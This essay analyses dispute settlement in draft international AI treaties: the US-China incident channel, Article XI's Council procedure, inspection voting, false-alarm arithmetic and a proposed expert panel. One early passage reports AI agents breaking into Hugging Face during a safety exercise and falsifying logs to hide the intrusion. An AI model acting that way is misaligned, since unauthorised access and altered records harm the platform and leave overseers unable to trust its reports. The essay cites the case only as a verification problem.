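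The American and Chinese arrangement dates from a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts from both capitals. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", although Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference does little harm in a press release, but in a treaty it could start an argument about whether both names cover the same systems.

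Neither government explained at the time what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

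Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models recently broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The break-in and attempted cover-up would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. False logs also complicate verification, because B could hand over its logs in good faith and still mislead a tribunal if one of its AI agents had altered them.

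Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Even then, the channel would only carry warnings. If one government denied that an incident had occurred, nobody would be responsible for investigating under the announced terms.

#### The Shenzhen summit in November

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. That day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled in the following days. The Dialogue was due to hold its next round in November, but it is unclear whether it did. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major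 breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not describe any.

The most specific result came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His wording, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), could lead to a dispute. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of a ban on autonomy for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule.

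VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. There is therefore no agreed text to settle which version is right. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

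### Article XI of the 2025 draft

Article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers disputes. Any party can raise a concern about an ambiguous situation or a possible breach by notifying the other state and informing the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body, and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The notified state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

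If this does not resolve the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying" it, and can request a challenge inspection. The Council may ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council determines that a state has broken the agreement, it may do any of the following:

- require additional monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI activities
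- require the state to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend that other parties take "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues adapted the clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cut its ten-day deadline for a reply to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. According to their commentary, parties are encouraged to take cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but Article XI itself does not mention the Court. The commentary therefore gives one party no way to sue another without the other's consent.

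#### The accusation against B

The table follows A's complaint through Article XI. A estimates that B's training run used 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the draft's limit of 10²⁴. B says it used 7.7 × 10²³ and that the model forecasts the weather.

| Time | Step | What Article XI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A notifies B, the Director-General and the Council | Task: A need not name the site, the dates or the size of the run |
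| Hour 36 | B acknowledges the notice | Proof: nothing follows from silence |
| Day 5 | B gives its figure and its explanation | Proof: B need not attach any records |
| No deadline | A asks the Council for help | Task: nobody has to write down the question |
| No deadline | The technical body gathers documents and holds closed sessions | Task: nobody has to decide how many FLOP the run used. Law: nobody has to settle disputed points of the counting method |
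| No deadline | The Council considers an inspection | Proof: "credible information" has no definition |
| No deadline | The Council decides whether B broke the agreement | Law: no rule says which version of the limits applies. Proof: there is no standard or burden of proof |
| No deadline | The Council chooses measures | Law: nothing links the severity of a measure to the gravity of the breach |

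Article XI sets deadlines only for B's reply, so the Council could take six months over the case without breaching it. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines measured in hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions, but these deadlines do not limit how long A would have to wait.

The draft handles B's weather defence better. It has no general exception for weather models, but its article on training lets the technical body authorise activities that the Director-General considers safe. B would therefore have to show that the technical body had authorised its run, which should take no more than an afternoon to check in the files. The parties would argue again about what a "weather model" is only if the technical body had authorised weather forecasting in general terms.

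The draft's counting rule still has the gaps described earlier. For example, it does not define when two runs count as one. The technical body can propose changes to technical definitions, which might fill these gaps for later cases. But if a definition changed after A complained, B could object that the Council was judging the run by a rule that did not exist when the run took place. Article XI does not prevent this.

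It also does not require the parties to preserve evidence. For a run that B declared in advance, the technical body can ask for saved versions of the model. If the run was secret, B could delete its logs on the day it received A's notice. The Council might treat the deletion as suspicious, but the article gives no guidance on whether it may.

Article XI sets no standard of proof, even for a decision to require closer monitoring. Article XII, on Protective Actions, sets a low one. A party needs only "credible evidence" that another state is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to, and a separate article presumes this aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without permission. A's estimate of 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP might be credible evidence even if B's lower figure were just as likely. The action must still be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but the acting state judges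 this first, and the Council reviews that judgment only afterwards.

### Could an accused state block the Council?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. Challenge inspections and all "proactive" decisions require consensus, but the draft does not define "proactive". A finding of breach and the measures that follow probably count as proactive, since no other voting rule fits them. No rule makes an accused member step aside, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own data centres and probably any finding against itself.

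If the United States or China accused the other, the Council would therefore work like the Standing Consultative Commission of the ABM Treaty, since both would have to agree. In cases against any other state, the two would act as joint judges. They could find a state without a seat on the Council in breach, and that state would have no vote and no appeal. A close ally of the United States or China would be safer, because the allied power could object.

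The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection. A similar rule here would leave nobody to decide a dispute between the United States and China while they are the Council's only members. If only the accused stepped aside, the accuser would decide its own case. Either rule can work only after the Council has grown, and new members can join only if both founders agree.

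A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids much of this problem. Published on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book about superintelligence, it uses almost the same Article XI but a different Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the parties elect. Each of the fifteen members has one vote, and none has a veto.

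| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Online draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council at the start | 2 members | 15 members |
| Vote to approve a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority of the Council (8 of 15) |
| Vote to find a breach | Probably consensus | Majority |
| Can the United States or China block alone? | Yes | No |
| Can an accused state without a seat block? | No | No |
| Who must approve the inspectors? | The accuser and the accused | The accuser and the accused |

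Both drafts require the accused state to approve the inspectors, as the last row shows. This weakens the online draft's majority rule, because B could lose the vote and then reject every name. In both drafts, the technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors. These lists would help if B had to accept a minimum number of names before any dispute began, but neither draft requires that. Both give B 24 hours to admit the team and allow other parties to watch the site and search vehicles leaving it during that time. Neither specifies what happens if B still refuses entry.

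The online draft requires a majority for most Council decisions but does not always specify whether that means a majority of all members or only of those present. Article X refers to a majority of the whole Council for an inspection. For a finding of breach, however, six votes might be enough if only the quorum of two-thirds, or ten members, attended. The Council might therefore need more votes to replace the Director-General, which takes a two-thirds majority, than to find that a state had broken the treaty.

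The two texts also distribute information differently. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body gives everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, which run their own verification efforts. In If Anyone Builds It, the agency keeps information about a declared training run to itself unless it determines that the run broke the treaty. It must then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. This requirement makes it harder for the Council to condemn B on evidence that most states never see, though a state with secrets might find the Scher draft easier to accept.

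#### Reviewing a strike on B's data centre

Suppose the United States destroyed B's data centre under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the run later turned out to be legal. B could complain under Article XI, which expressly covers misuse of Protective Actions. The Council would then have to decide whether the strike had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and the United States could block the decision. The other parties, including B, would have promised not to answer "measured" Protective Actions with reprisals or sanctions. B could argue that the strike was not measured, but it would need the Council to rule on that too.

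The missing clause on applicable law would matter a great deal in a dispute over a pre-emptive strike. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as a possible justification for acting pre-emptively. But Article 51 refers to a state that suffers an armed attack, and many lawyers doubt that it allows a strike against a danger that is still developing. The Charter also prevails over other treaties. A body that applied only the draft agreement might therefore approve the strike, while one that applied international law as a whole would probably condemn it.

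### Inspections without a vote

If voting is the weak point, a treaty could allow inspections without a vote. In 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, proposed that anomalies should trigger inspections automatically. For example, a power reading outside an agreed range could trigger an inspection of B's data centre without a Council decision. B and its allies could not block the visit politically, and A would not have to accuse B in public.

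The difficulty is the number of false alarms. On the invented figures used earlier, a country with 200 data centres would have ten sites in breach and 190 innocent ones. With the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate, one round of tests would produce this many alarms:

(10 × 0.90) + (190 × 0.05) = 9 + 9.5 = 18.5

Both draft treaties allow at most twenty challenge inspections a year in one country. If that cap also applied to automatic inspections, a single round of tests would use nearly all of it, and about half the inspections would be at innocent sites. Monthly tests would set off about 220 alarms a year in that country.

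Baker and colleagues favour graduated responses to ambiguous signs, which would ease this problem. B could first have to explain an alarm, and an inspection would follow only if an independent second test also raised one. With the same error rates, the number of inspections in each round would fall to:

(9 × 0.90) + (9.5 × 0.05) = 8.1 + 0.475 ≈ 8.6

About 94 per cent of those visits would then be to sites in breach. But the second test would miss one of the nine sites in breach that the first had found. A treaty could require that site's readings to go back for review instead of the site being cleared.

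Automatic inspections would miss hidden data centres, and B could still dispute what the inspectors' findings meant. But inspectors could at least secure the logs before that dispute began. States could also agree on a numerical trigger for inspections before they knew which state would meet it, instead of having to decide whether to inspect B.

### A political council or a separate tribunal?

Scher and colleagues chose a political council partly for speed. Two governments that already have the intelligence and the authority to act can decide in a day, while judges would need time to appoint experts, read submissions and hear both sides. A tribunal that changed a threshold overnight, as the Director-General can, would soon lose its reputation for fairness.

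Secrecy is another reason to prefer the Council, because American and Chinese officials could show each other selected intelligence without giving it to foreign judges. The dispute over the 9M729 missile suggests that the two countries might not share intelligence willingly, but they would have more reason to do so if each needed the other's agreement.

The strongest argument is that the agreement cannot work without the United States and China. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. His administration would probably oppose a treaty that let foreign judges rule on American data centres. Xi has called for more coordination, but he also said that the two countries should manage disagreements they cannot resolve immediately, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do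 ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). A council is better suited than a court to managing such disagreements. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported.

These arguments justify having a political council make urgent and political decisions, but they are weaker reasons to let it decide what happened. Once inspectors have secured the records, counting the FLOP used in a training run does not require the consent of great powers, and a panel can protect secrets by sending one cleared expert to read the logs. Speed also matters less once the run has finished.

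The first argument for a separate body is impartiality. If B competed with American or Chinese companies, both Council members might gain from having its hardware removed. Advice from the technical body would not fully solve this problem, because in the draft by Scher and colleagues the Council appoints and can recall that body's Director-General, and Council members pay the body's regular budget. B would have good reason to worry about who employs the staff, even if they are honest.

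An agreement could also require a panel to give reasons. Article XI lets the Council tell B to surrender its chips without explaining whether B exceeded the limit, failed to report the run or refused an inspection. B then cannot tell how to correct its conduct, and other states cannot tell whether they risk the same treatment. Giving reasons also makes it easier to treat similar cases alike. Without this requirement, if the Council counted two of B's runs as one but let an American company count its runs separately, nobody could require it to explain the difference.

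The online draft solves part of this problem for research. It has a division that interprets the categories of restricted research and answers questions from researchers and governments, so a laboratory can ask about a doubtful project before starting it. If the division also interpreted the term "training run", it would prevent some disputes, provided that the agency published its answers with the secrets removed. The division would be less suitable for judging a run afterwards, because officials who had already advised B that the run was legal would have an interest in defending their advice.

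A larger political council is not an independent tribunal either. The fifteen members of the council in the online draft might vote with their allies, as states often do in other councils. The elected members would make it harder for two governments to control every result, but they might also be more open to pressure from both.

### A modest repair to Article XI

The drafters could divide the work without removing the Council. These clauses would replace the second half of Article XI:

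1. The notice shall name the site, the dates, the estimated FLOP and the provision that State A believes State B has broken. State B shall preserve all relevant records from the moment it receives the notice.
2. If State B's reply does not settle the matter, either State may take it to a Panel of two engineers and one lawyer within ten days. The Parties shall choose the Panel's members before any dispute arises, and none may be a national of either State.
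3. The Panel shall decide, under the definitions and limits in force when the run took place, whether State B broke the Agreement. It shall apply a standard of clear and convincing evidence, may answer "not established", and shall publish its reasons without secret information.
4. The Panel shall decide within thirty days. Its decision stands unless the Council rejects it by consensus.
5. If the Panel finds a breach, State B shall accept additional monitoring for six months. Only the Council may order anything more severe.

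Under the fourth clause, a finding stands unless there is a consensus to reject it. The World Trade Organization applies the same rule to its panel reports, which can be rejected only if every member present agrees, including the winner of the dispute. The United States and China both accepted that rule for trade disputes. Under the clause, neither could block a finding against itself, because the other would also have to agree to reject it. The fifth clause gives the finding some effect even if the Council then fails to agree on anything else.

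The thirty days would be tight for a case with disputed logs, and a state could use up some of them by delivering its records late. The panel should therefore be able to draw an inference from a delay, or extend the deadline once. The clauses leave inspections and Protective Actions to other articles, and an inspection could start before the panel met.

If Washington and Beijing still refuse, they could limit the fourth clause to other states, but this would openly set different rules for the Council's members and give B less reason to join. They could instead accept the panel's findings as advice in disputes between themselves. The Council could still fail to act, but each government would have a reasoned opinion to consider when deciding whether to believe the other.
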